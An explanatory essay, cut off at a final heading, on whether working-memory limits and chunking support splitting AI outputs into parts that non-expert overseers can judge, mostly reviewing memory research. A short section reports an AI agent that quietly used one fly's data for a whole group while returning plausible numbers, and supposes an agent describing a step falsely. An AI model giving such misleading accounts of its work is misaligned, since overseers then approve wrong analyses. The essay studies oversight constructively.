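# Chunking and Working-Memory Limits as a Model for Breaking AI Outputs into Parts That People Can Judge

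## The problem, and the argument from working memory

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one core strategy is decomposition, which means dividing an output, or the task of judging it, into parts that people judge separately. People can keep only a few separate things in mind at once, but they cope with long and complicated material in large part by grouping it into familiar units, which psychologists call chunks. The argument from working memory is that people could perhaps handle very large AI outputs in a similar way, by breaking them into smaller and smaller pieces until someone without special expertise can judge each one.

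### Who oversees AI outputs

Human judgment of AI outputs matters at two main points. The first is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer asks people which of two responses is better, trains a second model to predict their choices, and trains the original model to produce responses that the second one scores highly. Raters' mistakes therefore affect what the original model learns. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model learns to sound confident.

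Second, people review AI outputs before using them, as when a programmer reads a change before it goes into a product or a scientist checks an analysis before relying on it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight ultimately depends on human judgment, even where much of it looks automated. Their examples include constitutional AI, in which a model rates responses against principles that people wrote. They also warn that people under time pressure make errors that training then builds into the system.

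The overseer is the person who must decide whether an output is acceptable. A non-expert is an overseer who could not have produced the output and could not reliably check it as a whole without help. This has little to do with general ability or seniority, since an experienced biologist may be a non-expert about the code that analyzed her own data.

AI rules often assume that overseers can do the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that governance frameworks require overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its outputs, and approve or stop its actions. They contain little about whether a person can realistically do this at each decision point.

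### Why many outputs are too large to check whole

The amount of work an AI system now delivers in one piece illustrates the difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time. The model itself is usually several times faster than the human. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the leading models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

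The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact length in hours. Faisal notes that most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

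METR counts only coherent units of work that can't be trivially split up, which matters to anyone who hopes to check such work in pieces. By its definition, a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. The working-week figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, which often don't need a human reader. It therefore shows how large a single piece of AI work can be, but only indirectly how much of that work people have to judge.

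Work without a clear test of success is harder to oversee. In one such task that METR tried, as Faisal describes it, models designed AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff had to score the designs themselves. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute call such tasks "fuzzy", as opposed to "crisp" tasks like proving a theorem. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong. They expect these to get harder to supervise, because more capable agents can design more elaborate experiments and produce more complex results.

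*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines per human-submitted code change rose by 105.9% in a year. Over the same year, changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the company attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. If the two figures cover the same changes, the amount of code per developer has roughly tripled. Review has not kept up. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups at Meta have thousands of changes waiting.

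The trend extends beyond Meta, whose tools are unusual. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites an analysis by DX, a firm that studies developer productivity, in which the median size of a proposed code change grew by 64%. Meta responded with a system that approves some low-risk changes automatically and sends riskier ones to human reviewers. This reduces the number of changes people must review but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to judge.

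A short output can also be too much for a person to check. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of an AI mediator that reads 1,000 people's opinions and writes a statement on behalf of the group. Anyone can read the statement in a minute, but they would have to go back to the 1,000 original opinions to find out whether it rests on any that nobody expressed.

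### What checking an agent's work involves

Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh studied how people check this kind of work in practice. Their report for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal) could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The report describes several problems that the team ran into.

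In one task, the agent had to use data on fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory normally works out averages for each fly, then averages those across the group. The agent returned a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the range that the team had set as correct. The researchers discovered only when they went back over the agent's steps that it had used one fly, with an unusually large amount of data, to stand in for all of them. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", since that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

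A second kind of error is harder to see. Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging at each moment. The lead researcher quickly checked such analyses by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and if an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs without an error message and the legs still alternate on the plot, so the plot doesn't reveal the error.

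The scientists argued at length about whether better instructions could prevent such trouble. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and let it choose the method. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent would only be assembling what the scientists had already worked out. Detailed instructions give an overseer a list of steps to check afterwards, but writing them takes much of the effort that delegation was supposed to save.

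Reading the full record of what an agent did is rarely practical either. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five agents worked together to answer a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce two city names, and anyone auditing them would have had to read 7,230 words.

This evidence comes from one laboratory, and the team designed the tests itself, but it does show what checking an analysis involves. The people who caught the fly error knew how the analysis should go, had time to retrace it, and were looking for faults. A non-expert doesn't know how the analysis should go, and often has no time to retrace it and isn't looking for faults.

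### The argument in six premises

The argument for decomposition as a remedy uses two ideas from psychology. Working memory is the small store in which a person keeps information active while using it, such as the first half of a sum while working out the second. A chunk is a group of items that a person already knows and can recall as one unit. Most people can't repeat back the digits 194517892001 after hearing them one at a time, but someone who notices the years 1945, 1789 and 2001 can produce all twelve digits by remembering three things. Psychologists call this recoding chunking. It depends on what the person already knows, so a child who doesn't recognize those years still has to remember twelve separate digits.

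With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person can keep only a few separate items in mind at once.
2. Chunking lets the same capacity cover more material.
3. Decomposition does for a judge what chunking does for memory.
4. The soundness of a whole follows from the soundness of its parts and of their fit, and a judge can assess each of these separately.
5. People can go on dividing the parts until each is within a non-expert's reach, and can combine the verdicts without much loss.
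6. The parts and summaries that the overseer sees are faithful to the output.

Therefore, a non-expert can judge outputs that are too large to check whole.

The first two premises are claims about human memory that psychologists have studied for decades. George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in memory at once, and Nelson Cowan put the number at about four in 2001. The third premise is the analogy, which assumes that what is true of remembering units a person already knows is also true of judging parts that somebody else may have cut.

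Premise 4 is about the output rather than the overseer. "Fit" covers everything that has to be right between the parts, such as whether one step uses what the previous step actually produced. Premise 5 adds recursive decomposition, in which people keep dividing the parts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the stopping point as a task "that a human could reliably oversee". AI researchers have developed the same idea under the names iterated amplification and factored cognition.

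The argument includes premise 6 because an overseer who cannot take in the whole output has to rely on an account of it. For a long output, that account will often come from an AI system, possibly the one that produced it.

The fly experiment shows how the premises would work together. Suppose the overseer has never studied flies and cannot follow the analysis code from start to finish. Somebody divides the work into questions. Did the program read in a speed for every fly? Did it separate the moments with the light on from those with the light off? Did it average each fly's speeds before averaging across the group? A person with no training in biology could answer the last question, given a short description of that step, and a "no" would have exposed the shortcut, which was not visible in the final numbers. If another question proved too hard, somebody could split it further.

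Further questions would check whether the parts fit together, for instance whether the speeds and the record of the light refer to the same video frames. The overseer would then combine the answers and accept or reject the analysis. This assumes that the description of each step matches what the program did. If the agent had written "averaged across flies" beside a calculation that used only one fly, the overseer could have answered every question carefully and still approved the wrong analysis.

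## How much a person can hold in mind, and how finely a person can judge

People who defend premise 1, that a person can keep only a few separate items in mind at once, often cite George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). The article had about 20,000 scientific citations by 2014 (Cowan, 2015, *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect*). Most readers remember what it says about memory, but its first half is about how finely people can judge a single thing, which matters just as much to an overseer.

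### Judging one thing on one scale

Miller began with experiments on absolute judgment, in which a person is given one stimulus at a time and has to say which of several values it has. In one, the researcher Pollack played tones of different pitch, asked listeners to identify each by number, and told them the correct number after each answer. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch hardly helped. A person who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another can't identify all ten in a single series.

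Miller called this limit the span of absolute judgment and measured it in bits. One bit is the information a person needs to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Each doubling of the alternatives adds one bit, so choosing among N of them takes log₂N bits. As Pollack added tones, the information in the listeners' answers rose to about 2.5 bits and then leveled off, which is equivalent to telling about six pitches apart without error. Other researchers found that people could distinguish about five levels of loudness, four levels of saltiness, and between 10 and 15 positions of a pointer between two marks. Miller calculated an average of about 6.5 categories across all the scales he reviewed.

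The span has exceptions. People with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, and Miller admitted he couldn't explain how. Cowan cites several recent studies in which training improved absolute judgment on a simple scale, which researchers had long believed it could not do. Training works when people find a way to tie their judgments to a stable frame of reference.

Nobody in these experiments judged an essay or a computer program, so the numbers don't carry over directly to AI oversight. But they give reason to doubt that scoring outputs one at a time from 1 to 100 conveys much more than scoring them on a seven-point scale. The training results also suggest that raters might do better with a fixed example of each score.

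### Why Miller thought the shared seven was a coincidence

Memory span is the longest list a person can repeat back correctly right after one presentation, and for many materials it is also about seven. Miller at first supposed that one limit explained both results. If so, the information in a memorized list should stay constant, as it does in absolute judgment. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a span of seven digits carries about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so people should be able to repeat back only two or three.

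Hayes tested this by reading lists aloud at one item per second. His participants could recall about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five words. Nine binary digits carry 9 bits of information, and five words carry about 50. People therefore recalled more than five times as much information from words as from binary digits, although the number of items fell by less than half. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately and got essentially the same result.

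Miller concluded that the amount of information limits absolute judgment, while the number of items limits immediate memory. He called these items chunks because people can recode what they hear into larger ones. The number seven appeared in both cases, which he suspected was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Cowan is less sure than Miller that the similarity between the limits on judgment and memory is a coincidence. He points to evidence that people judge each tone partly against the last few they heard, which would mean that even a single judgment relies on memory. Miller also discussed a third limit, on how many dots people can count at a glance. He put it at five or six, but later researchers found three or four. People who do well at this task also tend to do well at remembering arrays of objects.

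Even if the two limits turn out to share a mechanism, an overseer has to deal with them separately. Breaking an output into parts can reduce how much a person must remember at once, but it doesn't by itself make their judgment of any one part more precise.

### Three ways around the limit on judgment

Miller described three ways to get around the span of absolute judgment. People can make relative judgments, judge along more dimensions, or make several judgments in a row. He was writing about tones and dots, and the applications to AI oversight below extend his ideas beyond what he tested.

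An overseer makes a relative judgment by comparing two outputs, as raters do in RLHF. Miller called relative judgment one of the oldest topics in experimental psychology but reviewed no data on it. Its weakness for oversight is that a comparison shows only which output is better, while the overseer has to decide whether an output is acceptable. If two agents had both analyzed a single fly instead of the whole group, a reviewer could have picked the better report and still approved a bad analysis.

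Judging a tone on several dimensions at once resembles scoring an output against several criteria. Adding dimensions helps people tell more tones apart, but less than one might expect. When Pollack asked listeners to judge pitch and loudness together, their answers carried 3.1 bits of information, equivalent to identifying about nine combinations. Someone who can tell apart six pitches and five levels of loudness could in principle identify up to thirty. Pollack and a colleague later varied tones in six ways, with five values for each, which made 15,625 possible tones. Listeners rated all six features of each tone they heard and could identify about 150 kinds without error.

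That is far more than seven, but the listeners judged each feature crudely. Their answers carried 7.2 bits in total, an average of 1.2 bits per feature, which is little more than is needed to tell high from low. Miller concluded that adding variables increases total capacity but decreases accuracy on any particular one. He also described an experiment in which Chapman briefly showed people stimuli with three attributes and asked them to report one. They were more accurate when they knew beforehand which attribute it would be.

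A reviewer who fills in six ten-point scores after one reading may therefore give much less information than the scores appear to contain. Simple yes-or-no criteria, or a separate reading for each criterion, would fit these results better. The comparison is loose, since the listeners heard each tone once and a reviewer can reread. Overlapping criteria may still be useful. When Eriksen made size, brightness and hue vary together, so that each gave the same information, people's answers carried 4.1 bits, compared with about 2.7 when only one varied.

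The remaining method is to make judgments one after another, which for an overseer means checking an output part by part. Miller's example was speech, which listeners identify as a series of sounds rather than one very complicated sound. He noted that this method involves memory, because a person has to retain earlier judgments while making later ones. An overseer can reduce much of that burden by writing verdicts down. But someone checking whether step nine is consistent with steps two and five still has to hold all three in mind at once, so the size of working memory still matters.

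### From seven to about four

Miller's figure of seven came from a test in which people could silently repeat the start of a list while listening to the rest, or chunk some of the digits. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001), Nelson Cowan argued that scores on such tests reflect both a small central capacity and the use of these strategies. He concluded that the average adult can hold three to five chunks without these strategies.

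Experimenters remove them in order to know what to count, since recall alone doesn't show whether someone remembered twelve separate digits or three familiar years. Silent repetition causes a similar problem because it can keep items available that the central store could not hold.

Cowan described four kinds of evidence that avoid this:

- Experimenters can overload people, for example by briefly flashing a large array, so that there is no time to rehearse or group the items.
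- They can block those strategies directly, for example by making participants repeat a single word over and over while the list is playing.
- They can look for a sudden change in performance as the number of items grows. In counting tasks, people become markedly slower or less accurate beyond about four.
- They can look for indirect signs of a limit, such as people's tendency to recall long lists in clusters of about four.

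Miller was not surprised by the lower number. In an email that Cowan later published, Miller wrote that even in 1954 he had suspected that people reached seven by combining items they had rehearsed from the start of a list with items from the end that still echoed in their minds. He kept the number seven because it matched the results on absolute judgment.

The weak point in Cowan's case, which he acknowledged, is that most of the studies he reviewed contained no direct evidence about whether people were chunking. He assumed from the design of each task that they could not be, and took the similarity of the results as support for this assumption. A critic could argue that tasks selected for suppressing memory strategies will naturally produce low capacity estimates. The critic would still have to explain why such different tasks produce such similar estimates.

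He also left out tasks in which people have to work on the material while they hold it in mind. In one such task, a person hears a continuous series of items and compares each with the item three places earlier. This is difficult even though it seems to involve only three items, possibly because the person has to keep updating the set. Reviewing is often more like this task than like repeating a list, so an overseer may be able to hold fewer items in mind than Cowan's figure suggests.

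### Word pairs and chess positions

Researchers can test directly for a limit on chunks by creating the chunks in the laboratory. *Constant Capacity in an Immediate Serial-Recall Task* describes an experiment in which participants learned pairs of words and then recalled lists that included them. More training on the pairs led people to recall more words, but the number of chunks they recalled stayed about the same, counting each learned pair or single word as one chunk.

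*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) summarizes Chen and Cowan's follow-up experiments from 2005 and 2009. In the 2005 experiments, the apparent limit depended on the scoring. When people had to recall words in the exact order, they did about equally well on eight single words and four learned pairs, which suggests a limit of eight words. Under looser scoring, they did about equally well on six single words and six pairs, which suggests a limit of six chunks.

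When Chen and Cowan (2009) prevented silent rehearsal, participants recalled about three chunks, however long the list was and whether it contained single words or pairs. This is some of the clearest support for a small, constant capacity, but it held only when answers were scored without regard to order. When order counted, recall still depended on the number of words. This matters for oversight because a person following the steps of an analysis often needs to remember their order.

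Chess gives a lower estimate. In *Chunks in expert memory* (2004), Gobet and Clarkson tested twelve players, from novices to masters, who saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on a physical board or a computer. The researchers counted pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk. On the computer, players recalled fewer than three chunks on average, whatever their skill. On a physical board, the figure rose to as much as 4.8 for positions from real games. Gobet and Clarkson attributed the increase partly to the size of the human hand, because players can't pick up a large group of pieces at once and have to split it.

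They concluded that Cowan's four may be too high. But they ignored any piece that a player placed on its own, because such pieces were often guesses, and this lowered their count. For randomly arranged positions on the computer, including these pieces would have added slightly less than one chunk per position. With only twelve players, the study can't settle whether the true figure is three or four.

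### What the number counts

Memory span varies with the material. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, review earlier results that put it at 7.7 for digits, 5.5 for words and 3.4 for nonsense syllables. For visual material, one study found a span of four to five for colors but only one to two for shaded cubes. Cowan can explain the result for nonsense syllables, because a person who has never met one before may have to remember it as several sounds. The result for cubes is harder to explain this way. According to *Visual Working Memory Capacity and Proactive Interference*, researchers need equally careful experiments to bring the capacity for words down to four and the capacity for images up to four.

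Some psychologists model working memory as a limited resource rather than a fixed number of slots. In their models, people spread this resource over everything they are trying to remember, so each additional item makes the others less precise. An overloaded reviewer with fixed slots would lose some points entirely and keep the rest intact, whereas one with a shared resource would have a vague impression of all of them, which might be harder to notice.

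Other researchers still defend a number near seven. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares Cowan's estimate with Juan Pascual-Leone's. Pascual-Leone argued that Cowan had counted only the things people remember and not the procedures they are carrying out. Cowan had replied that Pascual-Leone's tests gave people enough time to rehearse and group items.

Morra and colleagues found some support for both. In one of their tasks, people saw colored squares and then said whether one had changed. Showing the squares for five seconds instead of about an eighth of a second raised the capacity estimate, as Cowan would expect. In another task, people learned to press a particular key for each of nine visual features and then responded to figures that combined several features. This task gave an estimate about one unit higher than the briefly shown squares did.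 The researchers concluded that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that in the squares task one unit goes to the operation the person is performing.

If that is right, instructions take up room that the material also needs, so a non-expert who has to keep an unfamiliar checking rule in mind would have less room for the material they are checking. Putting the rule on the screen might help, though these experiments didn't test that.

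*Dispelling the magic*, Taatgen's commentary on Cowan's 2001 article, raises a more basic objection. Taatgen accepts that people can remember only a few unrelated things, but thinks a theory of memory should explain this limit, not use it as an explanation. In his view, the limit arises from how the mind interacts with its environment, and there is no store of fixed size. This is a reason for someone designing a review process to test the actual task before relying on a limit measured on another one.

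In their 2026 experiments, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan found limits on both the number of items and the number of groups, which complicates the picture further. In the first experiment, 61 adults saw colors, shapes, symbols and grid locations one at a time, in sets of one or three, with a longer pause between sets. They then rebuilt each set in order. The table gives the average number of items they remembered, corrected for guessing.

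| What people saw | Remembered from the first set of three | Remembered from the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| One set of three | 2.60 | none shown |
| Two sets of three, of different types | 2.24 | 1.62 of 3 |
| One set of three, then three single items | 2.08 | 2.04 of 3 |
| Four sets of three | 1.54 | 3.07 of 9 |

The second and third rows both involve six items, but people remembered slightly less of the first set when the remaining items came as three separate sets. Memory for the first set also fell, from 2.08 to 1.54, when the number of sets stayed at four but the total number of items rose from six to twelve. To explain this, the researchers propose that people quickly combine some of the items in a set but often don't manage to combine them all. In later experiments without the pauses, the advantage of having fewer sets shrank considerably.

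Dividing an AI output into more pieces can give a person more to keep track of, even though each piece is smaller. The effect in this experiment was small, and it concerned simple images that people had to memorize. However, people remembered the later items better when each came as a separate set of its own type.

### How much premise 1 can claim

Premise 1 is well supported if it means only that people can hold a few separate, familiar units in mind at once when they can't rehearse them, group them or look back. Three to five units is a reasonable working figure. People can often hold more when they can use those strategies, and fewer when the material is unfamiliar or they have to work on it at the same time. The evidence does not justify limiting every part of an AI output to four elements, or to seven.

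Being able to look back at the material matters especially in practice. Cowan excluded experiments in which the items stayed visible during recall, because people could then repeatedly refill the same small store. Overseers can usually do this with a document on a screen. The limit therefore restricts how much they can consider at once, but we can infer little from it about how much they can get through in an afternoon. There is also a separate limit on how many related variables a person can weigh in a single decision.

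The argument for decomposition can hold despite this uncertainty, since it assumes that capacity is small, whether the limit is three, four or seven items. What counts as one item matters much more than the exact limit. A biologist may treat "average within each fly, then across flies" as a single familiar step, while a newcomer has to keep track of each operation in it.

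## What a chunk is, and how far chunking reduces load

According to premise 2, chunking lets the same capacity cover more material. Testing this requires a way to decide what counts as one chunk, and Miller admitted that psychologists had no very definite answer. The people in Hayes's experiment who repeated back five short words also repeated about fifteen speech sounds, and the result doesn't show which to count. Miller counted words because they were familiar units, which he said take a great deal of learning to form. Someone learning Morse code at first hears each short and long signal separately, then letters, and eventually words and whole phrases.

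Cowan later defined a chunk more exactly, as a set of items that have strong existing associations with one another and weak associations with other items. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks*, gives the example of the letters AWOLNASAMIA. Anyone who knows the acronyms AWOL, NASA and MIA strongly associates the N of NASA with the A that follows it, but not with the L that precedes it.

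### Chunks and mere groups

People also remember more when the material is spaced out, as when someone reads a phone number in groups of three digits. Some psychologists call this chunking too, but it doesn't require any knowledge of the groups. In *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory*, Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026) note that slight pauses between groups are enough to raise the number of items people can hold. They propose that each pause activates a separate set of neurons that silences the items just presented until the person needs them, so only a few items are active at any moment.

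In their model, a person who can hold C items without grouping can hold at most 2^(C−1) by forming groups and groups of groups, or eight items if C is four. The journal eLife, which published the paper, judged this derivation solid but the evidence for the model's robustness and biological realism incomplete. If the model is right, spacing alone, such as blank lines between the parts of an AI output, can double what people hold but can't produce the much larger gains that knowledge makes possible.

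Researchers usually work out where a person's chunks begin and end from how the person recalls them, because people tend to pause or make mistakes between chunks and to recall the items within a chunk quickly. The number of chunks can depend on the method. Gilchrist gives the example of someone who hears "The man ordered a scone and waited for his coffee" and recalls "The man ordered a scone waited coffee". One method counts this as three chunks, because there are two gaps, and another counts it as a single incomplete chunk. She also objects that such methods measure the result of chunking, so researchers learn little from them about how people do it.

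### Recoding binary digits

Miller's main demonstration used lists of zeros and ones. He described recoding them by grouping the digits, giving each group a new name, and remembering the names. The table shows how this works for a list of 18 binary digits, which nobody in the experiment could repeat back after hearing it once.

| Digits per group | The list in groups | Names to remember |
|---|---|---|
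| 2 | 10 10 00 10 01 11 00 11 10 | 2 2 0 2 1 3 0 3 2 |
| 3 | 101 000 100 111 001 110 | 5 0 4 7 1 6 |
| 4 | 1010 0010 0111 0011 10 | 10 2 7 3, with two digits left over |
| 5 | 10100 01001 11001 110 | 20 9 25, with three digits left over |

Sidney Smith tried this with 20 people, who could at first repeat back about nine binary digits or seven octal digits (0 to 7, each standing for a group of three binary digits). He taught each recoding method to five of them, who studied it for five or ten minutes until they said they understood it. Everyone's span for binary digits then increased, but by less than expected. Someone who can remember seven octal digits should be able to remember 21 binary digits by recoding them in threes. The shortfall was greater for larger groups. Miller concluded that the recoding has to be almost automatic, because otherwise people miss part of the next group while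 they are still naming the last one.

Smith then practiced each method in turn. He could remember 12 octal digits, and after practice he could repeat back 24 binary digits by recoding them in pairs, 36 in threes, and about 40 in fours or fives. The larger groups probably added so little because names such as 10 and 25 are two digits long.

### Two explanations of the benefit

Smith's results show that chunking helps people recall more, but they don't show that a chunk takes up less room in working memory than its separate items. Psychologists have proposed two explanations for the better recall. One is compression, in which a short code for the chunk replaces its separate items in working memory and frees room for others. The other is reconstruction, or redintegration, in which the items stay in working memory separately and fade as usual, but people can use long-term memory to rebuild a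 familiar group from what remains.

Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019), in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, describe reconstruction as a form of Bayesian inference. The probability of each possible answer is proportional to how well it fits the faded trace, multiplied by how common it was to begin with:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

Suppose a person hears the word "lisp", and what remains in memory fits "lisp" twice as well as "list". If the person encounters "list" a hundred times as often, inferring the word from both memory and frequency favors "list" by fifty to one. In experiments, people make this kind of mistake, recalling a rare word as a common one that sounds similar. An overseer who reconstructs an analysis from partial memory might likewise remember an unusual step as the usual one, though the experiments involved only words.

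Both explanations predict that people will remember familiar groups better than random ones, but they make different predictions about the other items on the list. If chunking compresses FBI into one item, people should have more room for the letters around it, whereas reconstruction should help only with FBI itself.

### Whether a chunk frees room for other items

Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019) tested this difference in *How does chunking help working memory*. They illustrate the idea with two lists of the same six letters, F-B-I-D-Q-B and I-F-B-D-Q-B. If people store FBI as one chunk, the first list contains only four items, so they should remember D-Q-B better in that list than in the second.

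In the first of four experiments, 20 students memorized lists of two or four words until they could recall them perfectly, even after a break spent checking multiplications. They then saw two lists at a time and had to remember both. Each list was either one they had learned or a random arrangement of other words. People remembered a random list better when the other list was one they had learned, as compression predicts. It didn't matter whether the learned list had two words or four. When people recalled the random list first, the results were 16 to 42 times more likely if chunk size made no difference than if it did.

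Each word in the experiment belonged to only one list, so a student who recognized the first word already knew the rest and had to remember only that word. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that any chunk takes up one place, whatever its size. Chen and Cowan's learned word pairs had the same weakness. Most chunks outside the laboratory share elements with other chunks, as FBI shares letters with many other acronyms.

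The second experiment therefore used well-known three-letter acronyms. Twenty students saw three rows of letters, one letter per second, and then recalled the rows in an unpredictable order. Two rows always contained three random letters each. The other row, at the top or bottom, contained an acronym, a single letter or, for comparison, three more random letters. When the acronym came first, people remembered the random rows better than when all three rows were random, but less well than when a single letter came first. So an acronym seems to take up less working memory than three unrelated letters but more than one letter.

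When the acronym came last, it didn't help people remember the earlier rows, although a single letter in the same place did. Thalmann and colleagues' explanation is that people have to store the letters separately until they recognize the chunk. Someone who has seen F and B can't yet know whether the next letter will be I or Q. Once the I appears, the person can retrieve FBI from long-term memory and drop the three separate letters. This leaves more room for later items, but the separate letters may already have pushed out or damaged earlier ones.

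The third experiment repeated the second while people kept saying "ba bi bu" aloud, which made silent rehearsal difficult. A single letter again helped more than an acronym. The paper's abstract reports a benefit to other items in all four experiments, but the detailed analysis of the third found no reliable benefit from acronyms. In the fourth experiment, with 32 students, the acronym could also appear in the middle row. An acronym there helped people remember the rows before and after it, so people can apparently recover earlier items if their memory of them is only mildly degraded. An acronym in the last row again gave no benefit.

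If reviewing worked the same way, putting familiar parts near the beginning would help. However, Thalmann and colleagues suggest that position may matter less when people see a whole chunk at once, as they usually do on a page.

### Why two-word chunks freed no room

Norris and colleagues thought the results with acronyms might depend on the unusual test, because asking people to recall one row at a time may have encouraged them to treat each row as a unit. They ran six experiments using more standard memory tests, each with 28 participants.

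The first three experiments used word pairs such as "grass seed" and "oil can" as chunks. In the first, people studied lists of seven words that contained up to three of these pairs, then chose which of two words had been on the list. They were right about 80% of the time for words in pairs and 73% for single words, however many pairs the list contained. Pairs were easier to remember but did not free memory capacity for other words, as reconstruction predicts. The second experiment added training until everyone knew the pairs perfectly, and the pattern was the same.

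In the third experiment, people had to recall the words in order, and they did remember single words somewhat better when the list contained more pairs. But most of the improvement came from one position in one type of list, and the researchers suspect this happened because the pairs left fewer positions where the single word could have been.

The results changed when the chunks were three words long. In all three experiments with these chunks, people remembered the single words better when the list contained more chunks, as compression predicts. Most of the improvement was in words that came after a chunk, which agrees with the results for acronyms. In the last experiment, people put 55% of words in the correct position when a seven-word list contained no three-word chunks, 76% when it contained one, and 94% when it contained two.

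Norris and colleagues infer that recoding takes effort. People have to recognize a chunk, replace its items with a code, and unpack the code at recall. Replacing two words with one code saves only one place, which may not be worth the effort, while replacing three saves two. They also think people may still use reconstruction even when they compress.

It is still unclear exactly how much working-memory capacity a chunk uses. A simulation that treated each three-word chunk as a single item reproduced the researchers' recall results. But for one experiment, the simulation fitted the results equally well when a chunk used up to one and a half times as much of the model's capacity as a single word. The claim that a chunk uses less capacity than its separate items has better support than the claim that every chunk uses the same amount.

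### The time that recoding takes

Norris and colleagues also review several older studies in which recoding helped less than one might expect. Glanzer and Fleishman trained people for nine days to read lists of nine binary digits. The people saw each list for half a second and then had to recall it. One group learned to read the digits as octal numbers, another learned to describe them in English in groups of three, and a third could use any method they liked. The octal group did worst, although that method had worked so well for Smith. They may not have been able to apply it fast enough.

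In another study, people spent 28 ninety-minute sessions learning to recode binary digits in groups of four. The training gave them an advantage of 40 to 50% when the digits came slowly, but only about 10% when they came four times as fast.

Unpacking a chunk also takes time. Huang and Awh showed people pairs of letters or colors and then tested them on one item. People remembered more when the pairs were familiar, but they took longer to answer, and the advantage disappeared under time pressure. This is a concern for review because overseers often have to work quickly.

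A chunk can evidently help people remember details that are not part of it, at least in simple displays. Chess researchers William Chase and Herbert Simon suggested that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, which people use to look up its contents in long-term memory. If so, a person who remembers "FBI" should forget any particular details of how the letters looked. Allen, DeStefano and Brady, in *Chunks are not “Content-Free”*, tested this by showing 75 people four pairs of letters in a mixture of bold and italic type. When the pairs formed words such as TO and WE, people remembered both the letters and the type better, although knowing the word gave no clue to the type.

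### How chess players acquire chunks

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) provides the best-known evidence that chunks come from experience. Chase and Simon gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner the kind of five-second test that Gobet and Clarkson later used, with positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. With randomly arranged pieces, the master had no advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

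This rules out generally better memory as the explanation. Chase and Simon argued that the master had the same small capacity as everyone else but could fill it with larger chunks, such as a row of pawns or a group of pieces that defend one another. A common estimate is that a chess master has learned about 50,000 such patterns.

Three players are too few to establish exact figures, and later researchers found that stronger players usually keep some advantage on random boards, possibly because a few familiar patterns occur there by chance. The large difference on real positions is well established. Adriaan de Groot had already found it, and his masters did better than this one, replacing 23 or 24 of 25 pieces.

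The choice of positions may explain the gap between the two sets of masters. De Groot used only calm positions from games between top players. Some of Chase and Simon's positions came from weaker players' games, and others caught the players in the middle of exchanging pieces. Their master complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that he couldn't get the sense of the unsettled ones. He placed 81% of the pieces correctly on a further set of positions without unfinished exchanges, compared with 62% before. An expert's chunks fit the kind of material that the expert usually sees. If an AI system solves a problem in a way that no human colleague would, even expert reviewers may be able to use fewer of their chunks.

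### The student who learned to remember 80 digits

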